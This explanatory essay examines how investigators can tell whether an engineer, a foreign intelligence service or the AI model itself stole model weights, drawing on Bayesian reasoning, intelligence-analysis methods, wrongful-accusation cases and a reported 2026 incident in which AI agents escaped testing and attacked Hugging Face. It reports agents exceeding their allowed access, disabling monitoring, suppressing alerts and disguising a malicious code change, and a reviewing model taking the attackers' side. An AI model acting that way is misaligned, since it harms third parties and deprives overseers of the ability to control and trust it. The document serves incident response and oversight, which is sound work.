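Investigators can also make the opposite mistake. If they dismiss every clue against the engineer as a possible forgery, no evidence can clear the model. The FBI's investigators reasoned like this about Brian Kelley when they took his composure as proof of his skill as a spy. It is safer to decide how easily a piece of evidence could be forged before calculating how it affects the case against the favourite suspect.

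### Where the numbers mislead

Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if, for any given suspect, one sign does not make another more or less likely. A California jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins of a 1964 robbery after a mathematician multiplied the frequencies of features such as a beard, a moustache and a yellow convertible to get 1 in 12 million. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968, partly because such features tend to occur together, as beards and moustaches do.

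The signs in the example case overlap in a similar way, because fast sessions and transfers during agent runs may both mean that the agent was busy. If the agent had been working almost continuously on a large job, its runs would coincide with most transfers, whoever made them. Raising the likelihood of that coincidence from 0.05 to 0.5 for the engineer and the foreign service lowers the probability that the model was responsible, before the discovery of the account, from 0.67 to 0.17.

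The priors are even less certain. Companies have some experience of employees who steal when they leave, but almost none of models that steal themselves. *ARCANE* (2026), a Bayesian system for identifying attackers, gains confidence from consistent behaviour across several campaigns and gives older evidence less weight, so it needs a culprit with a history. With the three signs in the first table, a prior of 0.01 for the model gives a posterior of 0.28, and a prior of 0.20 gives 0.91. A prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, and the FBI in effect gave its own employees a prior of zero while it pursued Kelley.

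A low prior for the model also means little until investigators compare it with the priors for the other suspects. At the trial of Sally Clark, a British mother accused of killing her two infant sons, a paediatrician put the chance of two natural deaths at 1 in 73 million, wrongly treating the deaths as independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the figure also had to be compared with the probability that she had killed both children. She was convicted, but the verdict was later reversed on appeal. Similarly, arguing that models almost never steal their own weights is a poor defence of the model if engineers almost never steal them either.

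The assumption that each suspect acted alone may distort the result most. The engineer could have told the agent to make the transfer, or a foreign service could have planted instructions for it. The table below adds both possibilities, taking their priors from the original shares of the engineer and the foreign service. It uses the same three signs, leaves out the storage account, and assumes that a directed agent leaves much the same traces as one acting unprompted.

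| Explanation | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, without the agent | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Engineer, through the agent | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Foreign service, without the agent | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Foreign service, through the agent | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Model, with nobody directing it | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The probability that the agent carried out the transfer is now 0.92, but the probability that it did so unprompted has fallen from 0.67 to 0.18, without any new evidence. Most of the evidence against the model in the first table supported only the broader claim that somebody or something had used the agent. Only evidence about where the agent's instructions came from can distinguish between the last two explanations and the engineer's use of the agent.

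### Heuer's alternative to calculation

Intelligence analysts can compare suspects without assigning probabilities by using a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Richards Heuer developed it at the CIA, and a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes it. The analyst lists every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues of different backgrounds, and draws up a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The analyst then works along each row, marking whether that item of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is provisionally the most likely, even if another has more evidence in its favour.

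Heuer wanted analysts to concentrate on *diagnostic* evidence, which helps to distinguish one hypothesis from another. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not which illness it is. The engineer's token has the same limitation. Analysts can also rate how easily someone could have faked each item. They then check how much the conclusion depends on a few items, report the likelihood of every hypothesis, and say in advance what would change their minds.

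In his advice on deception, Heuer distinguished unproven hypotheses, which lack supporting evidence, from disproved ones, which have evidence against them, and told analysts to keep considering the unproven ones. A good deception leaves little trace, so a lack of evidence is no reason to stop looking for it. Likewise, "there is no evidence that the model did it" counts against that hypothesis only if someone has looked where such evidence would be.

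The method can disagree sharply with Bayes' rule. Suppose each suspect gets one mark for inconsistent evidence and two for highly inconsistent evidence, and that the storage account would be very hard for the model to create. The engineer gets one mark for the fast sessions and two for the timing of the transfers. The foreign service gets two for the timing and one for the account. The model gets only two, both for the account, so it ranks as the most likely culprit, although Bayes' rule gave the engineer a probability of 0.85 on the same assumptions. The marks leave out the priors and count a likelihood of 0.05 the same as one of 0.01. Heuer warned that such a ranking is rough and that the analyst must make the decision rather than leave it to the matrix.

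Experimental results for the method have mostly been unfavourable. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use it or to work as they liked. The analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to, using 12 clues and each tribe's share of the population. Nine of the 25 who used the method chose the right tribe, compared with 8 of the 24 in the other group who gave an answer. Only 3 of the 25 took account of the tribes' shares, which serve as the priors, compared with 13 of 25 in the other group. The method did make analysts more likely to consider how diagnostic the clues were (20 against 8) and to test how far their conclusion depended on its assumptions (15 against 1). But few followed it fully, and only 5 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as they had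 been taught to do.

Real intelligence work is less tidy than a task with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence, such as informants of varying reliability, about whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The method did not make their probabilities more coherent. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people using the method tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, the same mistake as in the Collins case.

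In the latest test, *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 people with knowledge of credibility assessment to act as expert witnesses in a child abuse case. The method had no significant effect on their ratings or on their tendency to stress evidence favoring the side that hired them. The comparison group also weighed alternative explanations, as German courts require, so the experiment mainly tested what the matrix adds. Otzipka and Volbert describe earlier findings as mixed, with some studies reporting less bias among laypeople.

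These results are a good reason not to decide who is guilty by counting marks. They are less informative about the step an AI company may need most, putting the model on the list of suspects, because both studies supplied the possible answers, four in Dhami and colleagues' study and two in Karvetski and Mandel's. A company could use Heuer's matrix to check every clue against every suspect, then use Bayes' rule to weigh the suspects. Dhami and colleagues suggest Bayesian updating as an alternative to Heuer's method, though they think analysts may need software to help with it.

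### Pausing the model before there is a verdict

The company can act before it knows who is guilty. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) argues that judges should set the probability needed for a guilty verdict by minimising the expected harm from their decisions. By the same reasoning, each action an AI company could take has its own probability threshold.

Let *p* be the probability that the model is guilty, *C* the cost of pausing it, and *L* the further loss that a pause would prevent if it is. Pausing is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*. Suppose that stopping the coding agent for a day costs $200,000 in delayed work, and that leaving a guilty model running would cost another $50 million. The threshold is

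200,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.004.

In the three-suspect calculation, the probability that the model was responsible never fell below 0.04, even when the storage account pointed to the engineer. That is ten times the threshold for pausing the agent. The pause would be worthwhile even if only half of such alerts turned out to be thefts, and it would also stop an engineer or a foreign service that was working through the agent.

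Accusing the engineer requires far more certainty. If the company considers a false accusation nine times as bad as failing to accuse a guilty employee, it should make the accusation only if the probability of guilt exceeds 0.9. It could therefore reasonably pause a model it thinks is 95% likely to be innocent, yet decline to accuse an engineer it thinks is 85% likely to be guilty. In the meantime, it can revoke the shared token and block the rented server without accusing anyone.

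If the company stopped every copy of its main model, including those serving customers, at a cost of $10 million a day, the threshold would rise to 0.2. The company would then be justified in stopping the one agent immediately, but the rest only if the evidence against the model grew. The benefit of a pause also shrinks with time, because a pause at 05:00 cannot recover a terabyte that finished transferring at 04:23.

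## What follows when the wrong party is blamed

An engineer wrongly accused of stealing a model for a foreign power could spend years repairing the damage, even if prosecutors drop the case within months. Two Chinese American scientists have had similar experiences, and in both cases investigators had misunderstood a technical detail that a colleague could have explained.

### Two scientists wrongly accused of helping China

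Sherry Chen, originally from Beijing and a US citizen since 1997, forecast floods for the National Weather Service in Ohio. Federal agents arrested her in 2014. Yahoo News' *Chinese American scientist accused of spying for China wins $1.8 million settlement* reports that the authorities accused her of taking sensitive information about American dams from a government database and sharing it with Chinese scientists. In fact, she had only meant to reach a database she needed for her work, using a password her whole office shared.

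The Justice Department dropped the charges against Sherry Chen in March 2015, but the Commerce Department, which runs the weather service, fired her anyway. In 2018 an administrative judge ordered the department to reinstate her, and the department planned to appeal, according to Government Executive's *Merit Board Judge Reinstates Commerce Scientist Accused of Spying* (2018). The dispute ended in November 2022 with a settlement of $550,000 from the department and an annuity worth $1.25 million over ten years, according to Asian American Scholar Forum's *U.S. Government to Pay $1.8 Million in Damages* (2022). The ACLU's *Sherry Chen v. United States* reports that the department also agreed to give her a letter acknowledging her accomplishments.

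Armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physics professor at Temple University in Philadelphia, at his home in May 2015. Prosecutors said he had sent Chinese colleagues the design of a pocket heater, a restricted device used to make superconducting films. Other physicists, including one of the heater's inventors, explained that the drawings showed a different device, and prosecutors dropped the case that September. Xi kept his post as a professor. He sued the government, and in 2023 a federal appeals court allowed part of his lawsuit to go ahead.

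Chen's case closely resembles the example case. Several people used one password, and investigators treated its use as evidence against one of them. An engineer who shares a token with a coding agent is in the same position, except that the other user is a program that investigators may not know about.

At an AI company, staff with foreign ties would probably be the most likely to be wrongly blamed. Security teams there already expect China to try to steal model weights, and if they investigate someone with relatives in China, they will find calls, visits and money transfers that seem to fit, whereas they would find no such evidence against a model. The investigating institutions may also be biased. ACLU's *Wrongly Prosecuted Chinese American Scientist Moves Forward With New Complaint* alleges that the Commerce Department unit that pursued Chen discriminated broadly against Chinese Americans.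 After a critical Senate report, the department announced that it would disband the unit.

Investigators can't ignore foreign ties, because intelligence services do put pressure on people through their families. But the ties are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that a fifth of a company's engineers have family in China, that half of the engineers whom China recruits do, and that a given engineer has a 1% chance of being a recruit. (These figures are invented.) Learning that the engineer has family in China raises that chance to

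(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 0.025,

or about 2.5%. If a model acts on its own under a randomly chosen engineer's token, there is a one in five chance that the engineer has such ties by coincidence.

### A culprit that keeps its access

When a company blames an engineer for something a model did, the model keeps working under other people's accounts. Suppose the company starts 20,000 agent runs a day and one in 100,000 tries to copy out the model's weights. The company should expect an attempt about every five days. Suspending an engineer responsible for 40 of those daily runs reduces the expected number of attempts by 0.2%. The company may still believe it has solved the problem, and a few days without an attempt will seem to confirm this.

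The model may also be able to interfere with the evidence while the team interviews the engineer. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. California's attorney general cites this in a lawsuit against the company, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

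A fault that came from training will remain in every copy of the model, and may reappear in the next model if the company trains it the same way. No one will look for the fault if the incident is officially blamed on a disloyal employee. In early July, when OpenAI saw mainly a weakness in one server, it rebuilt the server and resumed testing. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that once OpenAI knew its own models had attacked Hugging Face, it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Publicity may also have influenced that decision, but a company that blamed an outside hacker would have had little reason to change how it trains models.

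### How officials respond to an attack by an unknown party

The greatest potential harm comes when a government acts on the mistake. RAND has tested how officials might respond when they don't know who is behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The exercise is part of RAND's "Day After AGI" series, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI able to do any intellectual task as well as a person. Girven puts the whole series at 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year.

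In each two-hour run, the players acted as the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

In the first half, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack for unknown reasons and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

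The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| An AI that nobody controls | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

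Smith and colleagues report that the players thought the United States could not both mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait and ask it for close cooperation against a rogue AI. If officials wrongly blamed China, they would therefore antagonise the country whose help they most needed and give the AI more time to spread.

The players also suggested steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Revoking the shared token in the example case has the same advantage. But the players favoured more aggressive action because they did not know whether more attacks were coming, so officials might not wait for a reliable attribution.

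The exercise does not show how often governments would make this mistake, or what would happen if they did. The players learned who the culprit was before they had to deal with the consequences of a wrong guess, and an attack that kills 26 people is a far more serious provocation than a missing file.

### From a missing file to a dispute between governments

A false accusation over model weights would start as a less serious dispute, but it would add to an existing one. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their answers. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and China called the charge groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

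Suppose the company in the example case tells the US government that a Chinese spy took its model, when the model actually copied itself out. The US government accuses China, which denies it, as it would if it were guilty, so American officials learn almost nothing from the denial. They impose sanctions or restrict chip exports further. Chinese officials know that they didn't take the model and may conclude that the Americans invented the theft as an excuse. If American intelligence officers then try to break into Chinese computers to find and delete the copy, which is still running on the rented server, Chinese defenders will see a real attack that seems to have no justification.

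This sequence is hypothetical, and either government could stop it at several points. An accusation of espionage does not usually lead to war. The danger would be greater if American officials thought the stolen model would soon give China a decisive military advantage, because they would have a reason to act before they were sure.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The US and Chinese governments have begun to prepare for a related problem. At the end of a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…*, 2026). They did not reach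 a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

Little is public about how the channel would work. Before the leaders met again in November, Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the channel's text would define an incident and who would be at each end. After that meeting, President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

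VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports analysts' views on what might trigger a message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. If Chan is right, a theft of weights that harmed nobody might not prompt a message.

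The channel would be most useful for establishing whose agent it was. Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese power company. The US government could send China the agent's network addresses, the credentials it had stolen and the time the company would shut it down. If the Chinese defenders found the same addresses and credentials in their logs, and the intrusion stopped on schedule, they would have good evidence that the agent came from that company. OpenAI and Hugging Face made their connection in much the same way.

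The same evidence would not show that the intrusion was an accident, because a government that had ordered it could also supply the addresses and stop it on schedule. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, called a hotline "a step in the right direction" but thought it unclear how either country would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The run records could help by showing what the company had asked the agent to do, but they might also reveal secrets about the model, and China would have to trust that they were genuine and complete. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

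The players in the RAND exercise wanted a back channel to China set up before a crisis, mainly to coordinate a response once both sides knew that they faced a rogue AI. The channel looks less suited to settling who was responsible. A government can't pass on what it doesn't know. If the victim had been Chinese rather than Hugging Face, American officials could have denied responsibility in good faith until 20 July, when OpenAI first saw the connection, even though an American company's agents had carried out the attack. And if an American company mistook its own model for a Chinese spy, Beijing could use the channel to deny the theft but couldn't prove that it had done nothing.

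### A thief who blames the AI

Now that the public knows AI agents have broken into other companies, a human thief can blame an AI agent for the theft. None of the incidents described so far involves an employee who stole something and blamed an AI, but Nickolas Sharp made a similar excuse when he claimed that someone else had used his PayPal account. An engineer who told an agent to make the transfer could also truthfully say that the agent did it.

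If the company accepts a false excuse of this kind, the thief keeps the job, the access and the stolen copy. The company stops a model that was working properly, and its researchers spend weeks looking for a nonexistent training fault. If the thief was working for a foreign intelligence service, the service keeps its source inside the company.

A government caught hacking a rival could use the same excuse by claiming that an experimental agent had escaped. The claim would be plausible after the Hugging Face attack, and an incident channel would give the government a convenient way to make it. Officials therefore need as much evidence to accept that an AI acted alone as they would to accuse another state.

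A company that sells AI agents may prefer to call an incident human error, because customers would be alarmed that its product had caused damage by itself, while a company facing questions about its management may prefer to blame an unpredictable AI. Governments may not be able to check either account. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on exercises they ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals exploited a fictional government-backed model. The officials knew that criminals were behind the attacks, but they had to rely on the developer's voluntary, and possibly biased, account of how dangerous its model was.

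### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

In early 2026, Amazon argued publicly about whether human error or an AI had caused one of its outages. The Financial Times reported in February that engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, had let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes that led to an outage the previous December. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to a summary of the report in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The summary also says that the company's AI tools had an operator's permissions and that Amazon did not require anyone to review their changes until after the outages.

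Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said the interruption had affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It added that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same mistake, but objected that in this case an AI agent had made it.

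The two sides disagree more about which cause to name than about the events. Amazon did not deny that the engineers were using an AI tool, Kiro, but called its involvement a coincidence. Nobody has suggested that Kiro meant to cause harm. It could not have done the damage without excessive permissions, so Amazon has a point about the access controls. But deleting and recreating a working system is an unusual choice, and a competent engineer might not have made it, even with the same permissions. To settle this, an outsider would need the run records and some idea of what engineers with that access normally do.

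A second dispute followed in March, after more outages. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that, according to CNBC, the reference to AI was removed before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon answered that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. It also noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. The deletion may have concealed a real problem or corrected an error. Amazon had a commercial reason to play down the role of AI, since it was urging its own engineers to use Kiro, but a motive alone is not proof, whether the suspect is a company or an employee.

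What the company blames affects what it does next. If the cause is user error, the remedy is to tighten permissions and retrain staff. If the agent's judgement was also at fault, someone needs to examine the agent too. Amazon's new review requirement would help in both cases, but it would not show why the agent chose to delete the system.

### Legal responsibility for an AI's act

Hugging Face did not know who was responsible for the July intrusion when it reported the incident to law enforcement, so it had no innocent suspect to clear when OpenAI came forward. The Record wrote that the incident was likely to raise questions about liability, disclosure and how well companies contain their models.

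Criminal law fits such a case badly, because the main US computer-crime statute punishes those who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but, as KQED observed, it had not told them to leave the test or break into another company's servers. State governments have instead looked at whether OpenAI took enough care. In August a group of state attorneys general wrote to the company. Iowa's Attorney General, one of the group, said OpenAI had badly managed a security test. Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August, which its Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

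California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The suit makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its unsafe testing is a *public nuisance*, an activity that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people.

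The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe only $200,000, although the state could argue for a much higher count. The court orders and the surrender of profits would probably matter far more to OpenAI than the penalty.

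Attorney General Rob Bonta doesn't dispute that the models carried out the attack, but he denies that this excuses OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blamed a culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI has described the incident as agents taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". Both descriptions can be true, since a company may be responsible for an accident even if no one directed it.

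OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He added that the company would keep working with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance.

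The suit gives AI companies a reason to hope that a person is responsible. If a spy or a disloyal employee had attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could have presented itself as a second victim, though it might still have had to answer for weak security. A company that finds its own model responsible may become the defendant, and the incidents it has disclosed may be used as evidence against it, as happened with the 80 that OpenAI reported.

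## An incident response that keeps the AI among the suspects

A company that would prefer a human culprit can guard against its own bias by settling its procedure before an incident. Much of the usual framework still works. In guidance revised in April 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to contain a cyber incident, preserve the evidence with a record of where each item came from, and look for the root cause. None of these steps requires the culprit to be human. But the guidance predates the attack on Hugging Face, and most of the advice on what to do when a company's own model is a suspect came afterwards.

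### The first hour

Under its plan of action after the attack, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when its monitors flag worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In the example case, a response that used all of that time would pause the agent at 03:10, an hour after the transfer began. At 1 gigabit per second, 450 of the 1,000 gigabytes would have left the company by then. The firewall should therefore block the rented server as soon as the alert arrives. Staff can lift the block in the morning if the transfer turns out to be a backup.

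Responders should then freeze the agent run rather than end it, because ending it may erase the text the model was working from. They should copy the run records, the token's history and the firewall logs to storage that accepts new files but doesn't allow changes to existing ones, using an account that neither the engineer nor any agent can access. METR's *Updates* summarise its October 2026 advice that companies treat such monitoring and logging tools as security-critical, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

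Recovery can conflict with attribution. In his SANS summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, Lee recommends rebuilding machines from clean copies of their software instead of reconstructing an attack path that the agents may partly have invented. This is the safer way to recover, but rebuilding erases the evidence of who or what used the machines. Responders who want to identify the culprit need to copy the disks first, even if that delays the rebuilding.

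Responders should revoke the token that the engineer and the agent share, along with any other credentials that either of them holds. The Cloud Security Alliance lists mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked at Hugging Face. Responders also need to look for accounts that no human created. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had set up, all of which would have kept working if the company had only suspended employees.

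The team also needs people who know the model. OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require specialists from several teams, including those working on alignment and the later stages of training. Some of these specialists may be the engineer's friends, so the company could choose substitutes from another group in advance and ask them to keep the inquiry secret.

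### Who may order the pause

On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff correctly traced the port sweep to the evaluation's agents but advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. If the new 30-minute rule had covered that alert, they would have had to pause the evaluation, because the alert was genuine.

The plan lets the people who are paged end an experiment themselves. OpenAI is also working on a system that would stop an evaluation if nobody answered the page, and on a tool to halt all evaluations of a given type across the company. When OpenAI published the plan in August, it had not yet defined who could make larger decisions, such as isolating systems or approving a restart.

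According to Lee, the post-mortem recommends that each agent have a named human owner and that somebody have authority, before any incident occurs, to shut it down. In the example case, the agent's owner might well be the engineer, who is a suspect and has just resigned. A second person, such as the security lead on duty, therefore needs the same authority and should not have to consult the owner first.

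The proposed Kill Switch Act would also allow federal authorities to halt AI models, according to Rep. Lieu's office. That could help if a company refused to stop a dangerous model, but it would do little in the first hour of an incident, when officials would probably not know that anything had happened.

Carrying out the order can take days. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and blocked the evaluation that day. By 23 July, its staff had reported that everything using that family of research models was shut down. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the research model. On 29 July, it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which staff had missed because it was getting little use. A company can't pause a model quickly without an up-to-date list of where every version is running.

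Before restarting a model, the company also has to monitor the route the agents used. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes Jake Williams, a member of the security firm's faculty, who says OpenAI knew its agents were exploiting Artifactory but failed to add monitoring that would catch them doing it again. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". Before evaluations resumed on 7 July, OpenAI did close the hole it knew about, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day. Better monitoring of Artifactory might have revealed this, though Williams has the benefit of hindsight.

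### When hosted models refuse the evidence

Nobody can read millions of lines of agent records in a few days, so investigators will probably need an AI to help. Hugging Face first tried *hosted* models, which run on their developer's servers. Fortune identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to submit large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code. Safety filters blocked these requests because the filters could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from a criminal preparing one.

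Bloch writes in *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* that the filters blocked every forensic query. Hugging Face's later report, quoted by Fortune, says only that the models refused "a large part of that work". Even a partial refusal is a serious problem during an attack, because investigators can't know in advance which evidence the model will process.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Software agents using the model went through more than 17,000 recorded events, worked out the timeline and listed the credentials that the intruder had touched. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

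Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need it, and the post-mortem reached the same conclusion. Lee adds that a process for requesting exceptions from a developer is no substitute for a model the company has already tested. A company that suspects Chinese espionage may be reluctant to rely on a Chinese model. Running the model on machines with no outside connection would protect the evidence, but the company would still have to test whether its answers were reliable.

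Some developers offer verified security staff versions of their models with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI let Hugging Face into its scheme after the attack, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. But PromptArmor, a security company, points out that Anthropic's scheme covers its Opus and Sonnet models and not Fable 5. Anyone using Fable 5 must also let Anthropic log the exchanges and have people review them, which is awkward if the evidence contains passwords or customers' data.

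An AI company investigating itself can avoid the refusals more easily because it controls the filters. METR's researchers at OpenAI also ran into filters against hacking, until OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters. METR calls this access crucial to its work, but it meant the researchers were relying on a model that had taken part in the attack.

### A suspect model as examiner

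METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to it or deliberately misled it. It worried that reading the transcripts might have made the model more likely to side with the agents in them. METR also found that the model often took the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

One example concerned the agent that submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking title. The first copy of GPT-5.6 Sol to review this did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second copy to look again. The second copy replied that the first might have overstated the problem, since the agent had obtained approval from the message board. That approval had come from other agents taking part in the attack.

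Other errors had no obvious bias. A reviewing agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the three researchers could check closely. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but says nobody could have done the investigation in the time available without AI.

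A company can reduce this risk by using a model from another developer as the reviewer. That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a different model may still sympathise with other AI systems or misunderstand the evidence. The company can also measure how much the reviewer misses. Suppose investigators mix in 40 old transcripts that they know contain deception, and the model flags 30 of them. It has missed a quarter, so its failure to find deception in the new transcripts is weak evidence that there was none. People should then read the passages the case depends on, including the commands issued around 02:10.

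### The employee as one hypothesis

The investigation file should record the known fact, that someone or something used the engineer's token, and list the engineer, the model and a foreign intelligence service as possible explanations. If the company goes to the police, it should tell them that a coding agent used the same token and that the company has kept the agent's records. Otherwise detectives may not know the records exist.

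The engineer also needs legal protection. In the United States, a company's lawyers usually tell an employee before an interview that they represent the company and not the employee, and that the company may pass on whatever the employee says. This is called an *Upjohn warning*, after a 1981 Supreme Court case. An engineer who hears it may want to hire a lawyer, and that lawyer will need the run records, which only the company has. The company should therefore promise in writing to preserve them, including any that weaken its case.

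If the engineer has to stay away from work, paid leave does less damage than dismissal, and it should have a review date. After ten days, for example, someone from outside the team could ask whether anyone has read the agent's records, whether the evidence still favours the original theory, and what would change the investigators' minds. The leave would end unless that person gave written reasons to extend it. A fixed review might have made the FBI consider suspects other than Brian Kelley.

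The review should also cover the model. A company under pressure to resume work may restart its agents within days while the engineer is still suspended. That would in effect decide the case against the engineer without anyone weighing the evidence.

### Outside investigators and their terms

An engineer or foreign government accused of theft has little reason to trust a company's investigation of its own model. In July 2026, after OpenAI's first admission, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal. Investigators would ask whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether it might have done something worse in other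 circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

METR got considerably less than this when it went to OpenAI.

| | METR's proposal in July | METR's access at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board |
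| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers |
| Training | Search the training data for similar incidents | Earlier incidents in training were out of scope |
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR had given OpenAI more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed it to publish thirty. In return, METR could describe the terms of its access and say whether it thought the deletions mattered. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

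METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its findings and praised OpenAI for being forthcoming. OpenAI had twice invited the researchers back, and on the last visit it gave them a much larger set of transcripts to fill gaps they had pointed out.

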